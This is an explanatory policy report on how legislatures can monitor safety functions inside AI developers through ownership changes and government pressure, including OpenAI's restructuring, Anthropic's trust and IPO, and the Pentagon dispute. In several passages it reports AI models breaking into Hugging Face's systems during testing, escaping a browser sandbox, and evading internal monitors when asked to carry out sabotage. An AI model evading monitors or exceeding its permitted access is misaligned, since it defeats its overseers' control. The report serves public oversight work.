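# How legislatures can monitor safety teams inside AI developers when control of those teams changes

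## What is an internal safety function, and who controls it?

An internal safety function is the staff, review groups and board committees inside an AI developer that assess a model's dangers and advise or decide on limits to its training, use and release. It matters most at frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. By 2025, twelve developers had published safety frameworks, which state the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. Laws in California and the European Union now rely partly on these frameworks.

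Legislators care about these employees because they are often the first people to learn that a model can do something dangerous. But managers hire them and can reassign them, a board chooses the managers, owners influence the board, and a government can pressure any of these people. A change at any of these levels may affect what the safety staff can say or stop, and it could happen without anyone outside the company noticing.

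### The parts of the function

Few companies have all five of the parts below, and the names differ from one to the next.

Testing teams try to draw out a model's most dangerous behaviour, for example by having it attack a computer system, and write up what happened. OpenAI's Preparedness team did this work. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had divided the team's work among existing teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the research leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. In both accounts, managers decide whom the testers report to.

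A developer may have a review group above its testers. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee drawn from several departments, reads the test reports and makes recommendations to managers. An appendix to the April 2025 version of the company's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets out the group's rules. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, appoints the members and the chair. Members serve one-year terms, so a new CEO could choose the whole group within a year without changing the rules.

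Some companies give the responsibility to one named officer. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Officer, named after the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the October 2024 version of that policy, the officer and the CEO together made the final decision on whether a model's capabilities called for stronger safeguards and whether the safeguards were good enough. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so a legislator should ask whether that division of powers still applies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic was the only one of the twelve developers to describe such a post in detail. An officer who shares in the decision has more power than a group that only advises, but both work for the company.

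OpenAI's board also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a major release until the company has resolved safety concerns, as OpenAI (2025) told governments before that year's Paris AI summit. The company's framework from two months later uses softer wording. Under it, the committee has "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can require reports from managers, while the board holds the power to reverse decisions. The directors also work under conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured during OpenAI's restructuring, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

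Most developers seem to lack the last part, internal audit. An internal audit team checks whether the company's way of managing risk works, rather than testing models itself, and reports to the board without going through senior managers. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues for such a team using the Three Lines Model, which is common in banking. The first line is the people who build and sell the product, who are primarily responsible for its risks. The second line supplies expertise, and monitors and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, whose head tells the board how far it can rely on the chief risk officer's reports of how large the risks are.

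Schuett points out that the people who test an AI model during training are often the people who built it, and they have reasons to want it released. Internal auditors could join the discussion of test results and challenge convenient interpretations. They could also check whether staff follow the intent of the safety framework or only complete its formal steps, and take reports of misconduct from employees who do not trust their managers. Schuett grants that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on the auditors' ability to spot bad practices. Most of the evidence that it helps comes from other industries, where researchers have associated it with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Those findings are encouraging, but they do not test internal audit at a frontier AI developer. Seven of the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling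 and colleagues scored got zero for internal audit.

Internal audit protects a board from managers who tell it too little, but it offers much less protection when the board changes, because the auditors then report to the new directors.

### One release decision, from test to approval

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. It was the first model the company had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the higher of the two danger levels in its framework. The case is useful because the company published a good deal about the early steps.

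Under the framework, automated tests come first, and their results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or ask for deeper testing. In early August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and it ran more tests, which it reports in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The testers worried that Astra had seen those flaws in training, so they built a new set from 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become known more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In an expert-led assessment, it also broke out of the protective layer of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

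The next step is a Safeguards Report, which describes each way the model could cause severe harm, the protections against it, and the risk that would remain. The Advisory Group can then recommend release, request more evidence, or find the protections insufficient and propose better ones. A model at Critical needs safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists some of them, including tests the model had to pass before staff could use it and monitoring that alerts a person who can stop the work. OpenAI had also paused certain training for two weeks after another of its models, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. On September 1, it announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release.

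The CEO or the CEO's delegate makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The Advisory Group only makes recommendations, so this is the obvious point at which managers can overrule the safety staff. Managers can also decide without the group, which under the framework "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The group recommends changes to the framework and managers decide on them, so managers can change a rule they dislike as well as override its application. Another clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI must then acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's, and judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

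These rules give the safety staff some power. The Advisory Group makes the final decision on whether a doubtful case falls under the framework. The company also commits to documenting the reports that the group receives, its decisions and its reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. These records may be the most valuable part of the framework for a legislature, because they should show whether managers followed the group's advice.

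The public account of Astra does not settle that question. In *Path to Astra* and in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, OpenAI wrote as "we". It did not give the Advisory Group's recommendation, mention any review by the board's committee, or name the person who approved the release. Neither announcement suggests that managers overruled anyone, but both could have read the same if they had. Most developers are less clear than OpenAI about who decides. Across the twelve frameworks, Stelling and colleagues often could not tell who held the final decision or a veto.

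These rules may not last. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, still referred readers to the same appendix. In August the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it mentioned no new version in either September announcement.

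### Who answers to whom

In political science and economics, a principal is a person or body that can appoint, instruct, fund or dismiss another, called the agent. A board is the principal of the managers, and the managers are the principals of the safety staff.

A legislature is far up the same line of authority. It passes a statute that puts duties on the company, and often has a regulator enforce it. The company's board oversees the managers, who assign the safety staff their work, including the work of complying with the statute. At OpenAI, separate legal entities are responsible for complying with different rules. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, which has its own board, is responsible for the European code of practice.

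A legislature does not appoint, pay or direct an AI developer's safety staff, and it cannot dismiss them. If a tester warns that a model is too risky and the CEO overrules the warning, the tester has done the job, and the matter ends there unless a statute creates a duty to tell someone else. Lawmakers can question the company's managers, require the company to report, or protect employees who speak up, but in each case they are intervening from outside in the relationship between the company and its employees.

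Distance makes two familiar problems worse. One is hidden information, where the agent knows something the principal does not. OpenAI's testers found that Astra, when asked to carry out certain acts of sabotage, could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI published this finding. If it had not, a legislative committee would probably not have known to ask about it.

The other is hidden action, where the principal cannot see what the agent does or how well. Schuett's worry about box-ticking is an example. Several developers have committed to pause work if their safeguards are inadequate, and a pause is extremely expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are fine. A thorough review and a superficial one can end in the same recommendation, so a legislator who obtains only the recommendation cannot tell which took place. To find out, someone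 has to attend the meetings, interview the staff or read the working papers.

### Patrols and alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the American political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, gives the standard account of how legislators cope with such problems. McCubbins and Schwartz distinguished routine ("police patrol") oversight, in which legislators regularly inspect a sample of what an agency does, from complaint-driven ("fire alarm") oversight, in which legislators set up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and step in when someone does. Critics had accused Congress of neglecting oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that Congress had mostly chosen complaint-driven oversight over routine oversight, and that this was a sensible choice.

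In routine oversight, legislators or their staff spend much of their time on conduct that nobody objects to. They can also miss problems, since inspectors see only a sample. With AI developers, timing is a further difficulty. OpenAI released Astra about a month after its first public warning about the model's cyber abilities, and a committee that held one hearing a year could miss the whole decision.

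Complaint-driven oversight requires far less of the legislature, because other people do the watching, but it misses problems that nobody notices or dares to report. McCubbins and Schwartz were writing about government agencies, whose decisions usually affect someone who knows about them and can object, such as a firm that loses a permit. Their theory fits a private AI developer less well. If managers overrule a warning and nothing goes wrong for a year, no outsider has an injury to complain of. Only a small number of employees could raise the alarm, and their pay depends on the managers they would be complaining about. That weakens the 1984 argument for relying on complaints, at least until the law gives those employees a safe way to report or puts someone else inside the company to watch.

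### Legislatures, regulators and the two ways control can change

Legislatures should leave regulatory work to regulators. A regulator applies existing law to particular companies. Depending on its statute, it may inspect them, receive their reports, order changes or seek penalties, and it can keep technical staff on one subject for years. The EU's AI Office, for instance, receives the safety frameworks of developers that sign the European code of practice. A legislature holds inquiries, writes and amends laws, sets the regulator's budget and makes information public. A legislative committee can reasonably ask whether Astra followed its own procedure, whether the regulator had the staff to check, and whether the law requires the right records, but it should not decide whether Astra's safeguards were adequate. In California, for example, legislators set a fine of up to $1 million for a developer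 that violates its own framework, but someone else has to establish the violation, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

Control over the safety function can change in two ways. The first is a corporate change, in which new owners, managers or directors gain the power to appoint, instruct and fund the safety staff. This usually leaves some trace, such as a sale, a resignation or a revised policy.

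Control can also shift to the government. The executive branch, meaning the president or ministers and the agencies under them, may press a company's managers to loosen or tighten a safety limit. This is harder for a legislature to see because the company's organisation chart can stay the same. The usual remedy is to rely on a regulator for information, but this can fail because many regulators are part of the executive branch, which may be the source of the pressure.

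## How have changes of corporate control affected safety functions?

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have all changed who controls them, or how, since 2023. Outsiders usually found out within days who owned or ran each company, but they had much more trouble learning what had happened to the safety staff, and in several cases they still cannot tell.

### OpenAI from the board crisis to the restructuring

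In November 2023, OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit whose board could dismiss the CEO. On November 17 the board dismissed Sam Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

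The evidence is mixed on whether a safety-minded board at OpenAI lost to commercial interests. OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed Sam Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. People still dispute what happened. Whatever the reason, the board had clear legal power to dismiss him but could not enforce its decision, because the staff and investors could take much of the company's value elsewhere. A legislator who relied only on the bylaws would have overestimated the directors' power.

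Four months before the crisis, OpenAI had set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Jan Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who voted Altman out. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and within days Bloomberg reported that the team no longer existed. OpenAI told Bloomberg it was integrating the group more deeply into its research.

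Leike was more critical, writing publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune then reported, citing several unnamed people, that the team never received its promised share of compute and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Anonymous claims deserve some caution, but Leike made a similar complaint under his own name. He moved to Anthropic, where he leads work on alignment, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). OpenAI therefore lost his expertise to another developer.

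The promise covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and later purchases would not increase that amount. If the company's total compute grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of it. OpenAI also did not publish a schedule or a unit of measurement, so nobody outside the company could have checked whether it was keeping the promise.

In October 2024 Miles Brundage announced that he was leaving OpenAI and that the AGI Readiness team, which he led, was closing. The team had advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AI that matches people at most work. In February 2026 Platformer reported that OpenAI had closed its Mission Alignment team, which the company described as a routine reorganisation. The division of the Preparedness team's work became public that August. These teams did different jobs, though critics sometimes list the changes together as one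 series of cuts. Mission Alignment mainly explained the company's purpose to employees and the public, so closing it would not have removed any model tests. Preparedness ran the tests used to decide whether a model counts as dangerous, so a change there matters much more.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was changing its legal form, an effort that began with Altman's removal and return, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, opened a review in October 2024 and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". After pressure from both offices, OpenAI changed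 the plan so that the nonprofit would keep control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also has a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would own about 26% of the business, LAist reported, and Microsoft, employees and other investors would hold the rest.

### What the attorneys general required

In October 2025, Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings and California Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object to OpenAI's recapitalization, subject to conditions. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists Delaware's conditions, and the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Department of Justice, 2025) gives the fuller text.

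The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit. It oversees safety and security in the development and deployment of models by OpenAI and the companies OpenAI controls. It can require protective measures, up to halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The Preparedness Framework's wording is considerably weaker. California also required a contract between the nonprofit and the corporation that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must send the contract and any material amendments to the attorney general.

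The conditions protect the independence of the committee's chair more than that of its other members. The chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the corporation's. The chair can attend all of the corporation's board and committee meetings, and receives whatever its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety. Zico Kolter, who already led the committee, remained chair. Within a year, at least one more director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. The other directors can sit on both boards. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

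Senior people from the corporation must also be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. The nonprofit must give the office 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a reduction in its right to appoint the corporation's directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The office can hire experts to review such a change and charge the nonprofit for them. OpenAI must also give notice before materially changing the committee's authority. Delaware secured advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance".

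These powers are useful but have gaps. California's list does not include closing or dividing a safety team, so managers could have broken up Preparedness without giving notice. The information goes to the attorneys general, and neither agreement requires them to pass it to a legislature. The arrangement is also not permanent. The nonprofit's board can give up the special shares that give it control, and a future attorney general could agree with OpenAI to end the memorandum.

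Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman is the best public evidence that the committee can slow a release. He testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had caused other delays by asking for more data, and he reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain quotes the testimony in its September 2026 review of the agreements. It is some evidence against Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) when the deal was announced that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business. The committee existed before the restructuring, so the delays may have happened before it too. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI disclosed when they happened and why.

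The same review is less encouraging about the committee's capacity. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaigners found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the corporation. With the deadline about a month away, OpenAI had not named the second nonprofit-only director. It had added two directors to both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain is a critic of the restructuring and interprets this evidence harshly, but Taylor's description does fit poorly with an agreement that gives the nonprofit's committee a right of approval.

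The scope of the approval right is also unclear. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in internal testing, so a power to halt releases would not have stopped them. The approval right might have stopped them if it covers decisions about how to run dangerous tests. OpenAI has not published the contract that would settle this.

### xAI and SpaceX

On February 2, 2026, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, announced that it had bought xAI, his AI company. The purchase formally gave xAI an entirely new owner, but Musk remained in charge because he ran both companies.

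The known departures from xAI's safety staff began before the sale. CNN reported in January that three members of the already small safety team had left in the weeks before xAI's chatbot, Grok, caused an international scandal by producing sexualised images of real people. CNN's sources also said Musk was unhappy with restrictions on the chatbot. Soon after the merger, a former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. Musk explained that month's wider departures by saying he had reorganised the company to work faster and had to part with some people.

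A written safety policy is easier to trace through a change of control than the staff who apply it, and it can remain published after they leave. In August 2025, before its merger with SpaceX, xAI published a risk management framework with tests and thresholds for dangerous behaviour. SpaceX's merger announcement was mostly about putting data centres in orbit and did not explain who would apply the framework afterwards.

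The merger probably did not cause the first losses, and accounts of what came later rely heavily on anonymous former employees. These accounts are consistent with a safety function that had become very weak under Musk, both before and after the merger. An investigator would need staff lists and budgets from late 2025 and from the months after February to separate the effect of the merger from that of Musk's existing preferences.

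### Anthropic's trust and its pause pledge

Anthropic tried to settle control in advance by creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic describes them as having expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust holds Class T shares, which carry no right to profits but let the trustees elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) sets out the original design, under which the trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and finally three. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

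Anthropic's trust can now elect and remove a majority of the company's board, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot itself dismiss the CEO. The trustees would have to persuade the directors to do so, or replace them with others who would. OpenAI's experience in 2023 is a reason to doubt that this would be simple.

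Anthropic's directors also have a different duty from OpenAI's. They must balance stockholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects, and the filing's summary of that duty includes no exception for safety. A director appointed by the trust could therefore weigh lost revenue against a safety measure and still fulfill that duty.

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened a safety commitment without any change of owner. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, dropped an earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it would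 not help anyone for Anthropic to stop while rivals pushed ahead. Anthropic instead committed to publishing safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

Kaplan's argument is serious, since a pause by the most careful company could leave the least careful one in front. But it applies when a pause would hurt Anthropic most, which is also when outsiders would most want a binding promise. The timing complicates things further, because the Pentagon was then pressing the company to loosen its limits on military use. Under the October 2024 policy, the board approved revisions after consulting the trust. The trustees' advice would be worth knowing, because this tested whether they act as a check.

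### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company priced them at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), and the sale raised about $81 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Despite the sale's size, the share structure gives the new owners little influence over the company.

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold, through a company called Founder LLC, a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders decide by majority how to cast those votes, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Public investors get one vote per share and cannot outvote them. This arrangement protects Anthropic's managers from impatient stockholders,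 partly by giving those managers more power.

It is less clear how far the trust can restrain the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Employees vote on certain matters through another special class of shares, and he reads their votes as almost entirely proportional to the stock they have pledged to charity. If he is right, the trust can resist a hostile investor more easily than a determined management that has its employees' support. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body.

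Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company", so it doesn't need a fully independent nominating committee. It has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, Reuters reported in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The board also has a safety and risk committee of two outside directors: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Once most founders have left and their special share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a sudden takeover of the board harder.

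Investors without votes can still exert pressure, because a falling share price makes it harder to raise money and to keep employees who own shares. Anthropic warned buyers that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, which should make a costly delay easier to defend if stockholders sue. Mowshowitz, however, finds that Anthropic plays down the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety in the filing. By his account, Anthropic told investors it would accept embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing access) but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

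A stock market listing most clearly helps a legislature by giving it more information about the company. Anthropic submitted its first draft confidentially on June 1, and the full filing did not become public until October 26. United States securities rules now require the company to disclose a change of control, or the departure of a director or top officer, within four business days. The rule usually doesn't cover the head of a safety team, so the company could lose one without telling investors.

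OpenAI does not plan to list its shares until 2027. Its nonprofit must approve in writing any new class of shares that can vote for directors, which gives the nonprofit a strong position if it uses this power. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that this control, and the safety committee's contractual rights, would survive a listing. An ordinary sale of shares might not trigger California's 21-day notice, because it does not necessarily change who controls the corporation. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, listed in June 2026, and Reuters described the offering as concentrating power with Musk.

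### Relocation or reduction?

The table sets out what outsiders learned about the main changes, and when.

| Change | Date | Who decided | How outsiders learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dismisses and reinstates Altman | November 17–21, 2023 | Nonprofit board, then under pressure from staff and investors | Company announcements | Within a day |
| Superalignment goes short of promised compute | Between July 2023 and May 2024 | Managers | Leike's posts; Fortune's unnamed sources | Up to ten months |
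| OpenAI closes Superalignment | May 2024 | Managers | Bloomberg | Days after its leaders resigned |
| OpenAI restructures | October 28, 2025 | OpenAI's board, with the attorneys general not objecting | Official statements | None; the plan had been public for a year |
| xAI loses safety staff | Around the end of 2025 | Unclear | CNN | Weeks |
| SpaceX buys xAI | February 2, 2026 | Musk's two companies | Company announcement | None known |
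| Anthropic drops its pause pledge | February 24, 2026 | Anthropic's board, under its own rules | Published policy | None |
| OpenAI divides Preparedness | By August 2026 | Managers | Financial Times | Unclear |
| Anthropic's founders gain 50.1% of general votes | November 2026 | Anthropic, through its new share structure | Leaked draft, then public filing | None; known two months ahead |

Companies announced changes of ownership themselves, often because the law or their investors required it. News of changes to safety teams mostly came from journalists and departing employees. Some of those employees had signed terms that forbade them to criticise the company, so the public record of these changes is probably incomplete.

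The reorganisations did not necessarily all weaken safety. Companies usually explain them by saying that safety specialists do more good close to the people building the models, where they hear about problems early and can get them fixed. That is plausible, since a separate team's reports can go unread even when they are excellent. But moving specialists this way makes them less independent. Under the Three Lines Model, a tester who moves from a central safety team into a product team moves from the second line to the first, and now works for someone who wants the product to ship. OpenAI says the research leads for Preparedness still report to the head of safety, which would avoid most of this loss of independence if true.

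Compute is probably the easiest thing to check. An investigator would ask how many hours of processor time the safety work received before and after the change, what share of the company's total that was, and how many requests managers refused. Both the quantity and the share matter, because a growing company can give its safety staff more compute every year while their share falls. In the Superalignment case, the reported refusals came before the closure. If those reports are right, the function had been shrinking for months while it kept its name and two leaders, so the organisation chart would not have shown the decline.

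Budgets and staff lists need similar care. If ten testers move to other departments and all still test models full-time, the company has moved the work. If five now spend most of their week improving products, it has cut testing without dismissing anyone. Headcount is the same in both cases, so the investigator has to ask what people do and whether anyone has taken over the tasks of those who left.

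Overruled advice is the most direct evidence of how a change of control has affected a safety team's influence, but counting the cases can mislead. If managers rejected six safety recommendations in the year before a reorganisation and one in the year after, they may have started to listen, or the staff may have stopped recommending anything the managers would dislike. To tell which, an investigator would need to see the recommendations and their drafts, and to know how much time the staff had for testing.

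A record of overruled warnings would have contained nothing about the advice OpenAI's responders gave in the Hugging Face incident, because managers apparently did not have to overrule anyone. According to Not For Private Gain's timeline, the responders linked suspicious activity to the cyber tests on June 27 and advised that stopping the tests "was not required". The company resumed the tests on July 7, after a crash and a repair, and the break-in followed within days. The incident is good evidence of poor safety practice in 2026, but weak evidence that the restructuring caused it. Nobody has published comparable records from before October 2025, and OpenAI may have been just as careless then.

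Comparing safety functions before and after a change of control depends on records that predate the change. By the time a legislature hears of a reorganisation, the old team's managers may have left and its files may have passed to people with no reason to keep them.

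## How can the executive branch influence a developer's safety decisions?

A government can affect what a developer's safety staff can do without owning shares or holding a board seat. It can buy the company's models or refuse to, restrict their export, negotiate promises with the managers, and open an investigation. The Trump administration did all of these in 2026. It pressed for looser limits in one case and imposed tighter ones in another, so legislators should not assume they know which an administration will seek.

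### Procurement: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that it was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, then disagreed over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's model. The department wanted to be able to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic accepted all lawful uses except mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*.

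Amodei said that in February 2026 officials threatened to drop Claude from their systems and to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". He said they also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to force the company to remove its safeguards. Amodei thought it contradictory to call Anthropic a danger while treating Claude as essential. He refused to remove the safeguards, and Hegseth ordered that Anthropic be designated a supply chain risk.

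The department relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. The courts reached different results largely because the laws are worded differently, as PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains. One statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, defines a supply-chain risk mainly in terms of an adversary's malicious conduct. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled the designation under that statute unlawful. The broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate how a technology operates. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude under that Act.

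ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, argued that her colleagues had read the word "manipulate" too broadly. The ruling lets the department remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in the department's work, but other federal agencies can still use it. When the court ruled, Lin's decision remained in effect and Anthropic was considering whether to seek further review.

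The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond surveillance and weapons. The judges relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. PJ Media reports that the court record also describes Claude refusing requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Ordinary safety training can produce refusals like those. A developer that wants military business now has a reason to ask its safety staff for a more compliant model, even if no official requests one.

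The Pentagon has a reasonable case as a customer. A commander needs to know that software will perform a lawful task when needed, and the department is free to reject a product whose terms it dislikes. But the designation also restricts what contractors may use. Anthropic kept its two limits and is losing the business. Another company might have dropped them quietly, and the only evidence would have been a changed contract and perhaps a revised usage policy, which a committee would have to know to request.

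Congress wrote both statutes, so it could also settle whether a restriction that a company openly declares counts as a supply-chain risk.

### Release restrictions and the senators' letter

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. The department used a rarely invoked power over exports and cited an undisclosed national-security concern, which later turned out to be a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model past its safety limits. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. After private negotiations, some trusted partners got Mythos 5 back on June 26, and the department lifted all the controls on June 30. OpenAI also limited access to its newest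 model, GPT-5.6, on June 26, after discussions with the administration.

Five Democratic senators gave this account in an August 3 letter to six senior officials (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). An order of this kind overrides a company's own release process, whatever its safety staff had concluded, though safety advocates might welcome the tighter limits in this case. It could also interrupt the safety staff's work, since any foreign testers would lose access to the model they were supposed to examine. The senators do not report whether that happened.

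The senators accepted that the administration may have been responding to real dangers. They asked nine questions about the policy behind its actions, including what standards officials apply, which laws they rely on, who makes the decision, and how a company can present technical evidence or appeal. Executive Order 14409 already provides for voluntary government review of frontier models before release, but the senators argued that a reliable process needs a statute.

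In their seventh question, the one that matters most for monitoring safety teams, they ask about changes to a model that officials have requested "formally or informally", including under the threat of export controls, and how agencies record these requests. An informal request leaves no order for anyone to publish or challenge. The phrase "following discussions" doesn't show whether OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 was a free choice, a response to a warning, or something in between.

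The senators asked for an answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Their letter did not legally compel a reply, so officials faced no legal penalty for a late or empty one. Much of the letter is about competition with China. The senators wrote that shares in one Chinese AI lab had roughly doubled after the June order, and warned that customers would turn to foreign models if American ones could suddenly become unavailable. The administration could address that concern with more predictable rules and still tell Congress very little about individual decisions.

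### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The agreement is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes its terms at length. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It will assign an internal team to ensure that these controls work, and bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to make a separate assessment. An independent board committee will receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

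If the companies carry this out, they would have something close to the internal audit that Schuett proposed. But the four commitments do not specify who appoints the internal team or whether managers can edit its findings before the directors see them. Each company can also choose its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A legislator who obtained two audit reports might therefore be unable to compare them.

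On December 3, administration officials met with the signatories to set dates. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They made a weaker promise about the board committee, saying they "will aim to" have it meet by that same date to review compliance.

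A company that misses these dates breaks no law. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name* (2026), notes that an executive order Trump signed the same day also places no duties on private companies. The firm adds that voluntary commitments can come to shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. Signatories also have a more immediate reason to comply, because they deal with the same administration over contracts and exports. That gives the White House some influence over how they organise safety work. It could use that influence to speed up an audit, or it could let a company miss a deadline without announcing it.

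Under the four commitments, auditors send their reports to the company's board, not to Congress. A legislature that wants a report must ask the company or the White House for it, though the White House may not have a copy.

### The FTC's demands

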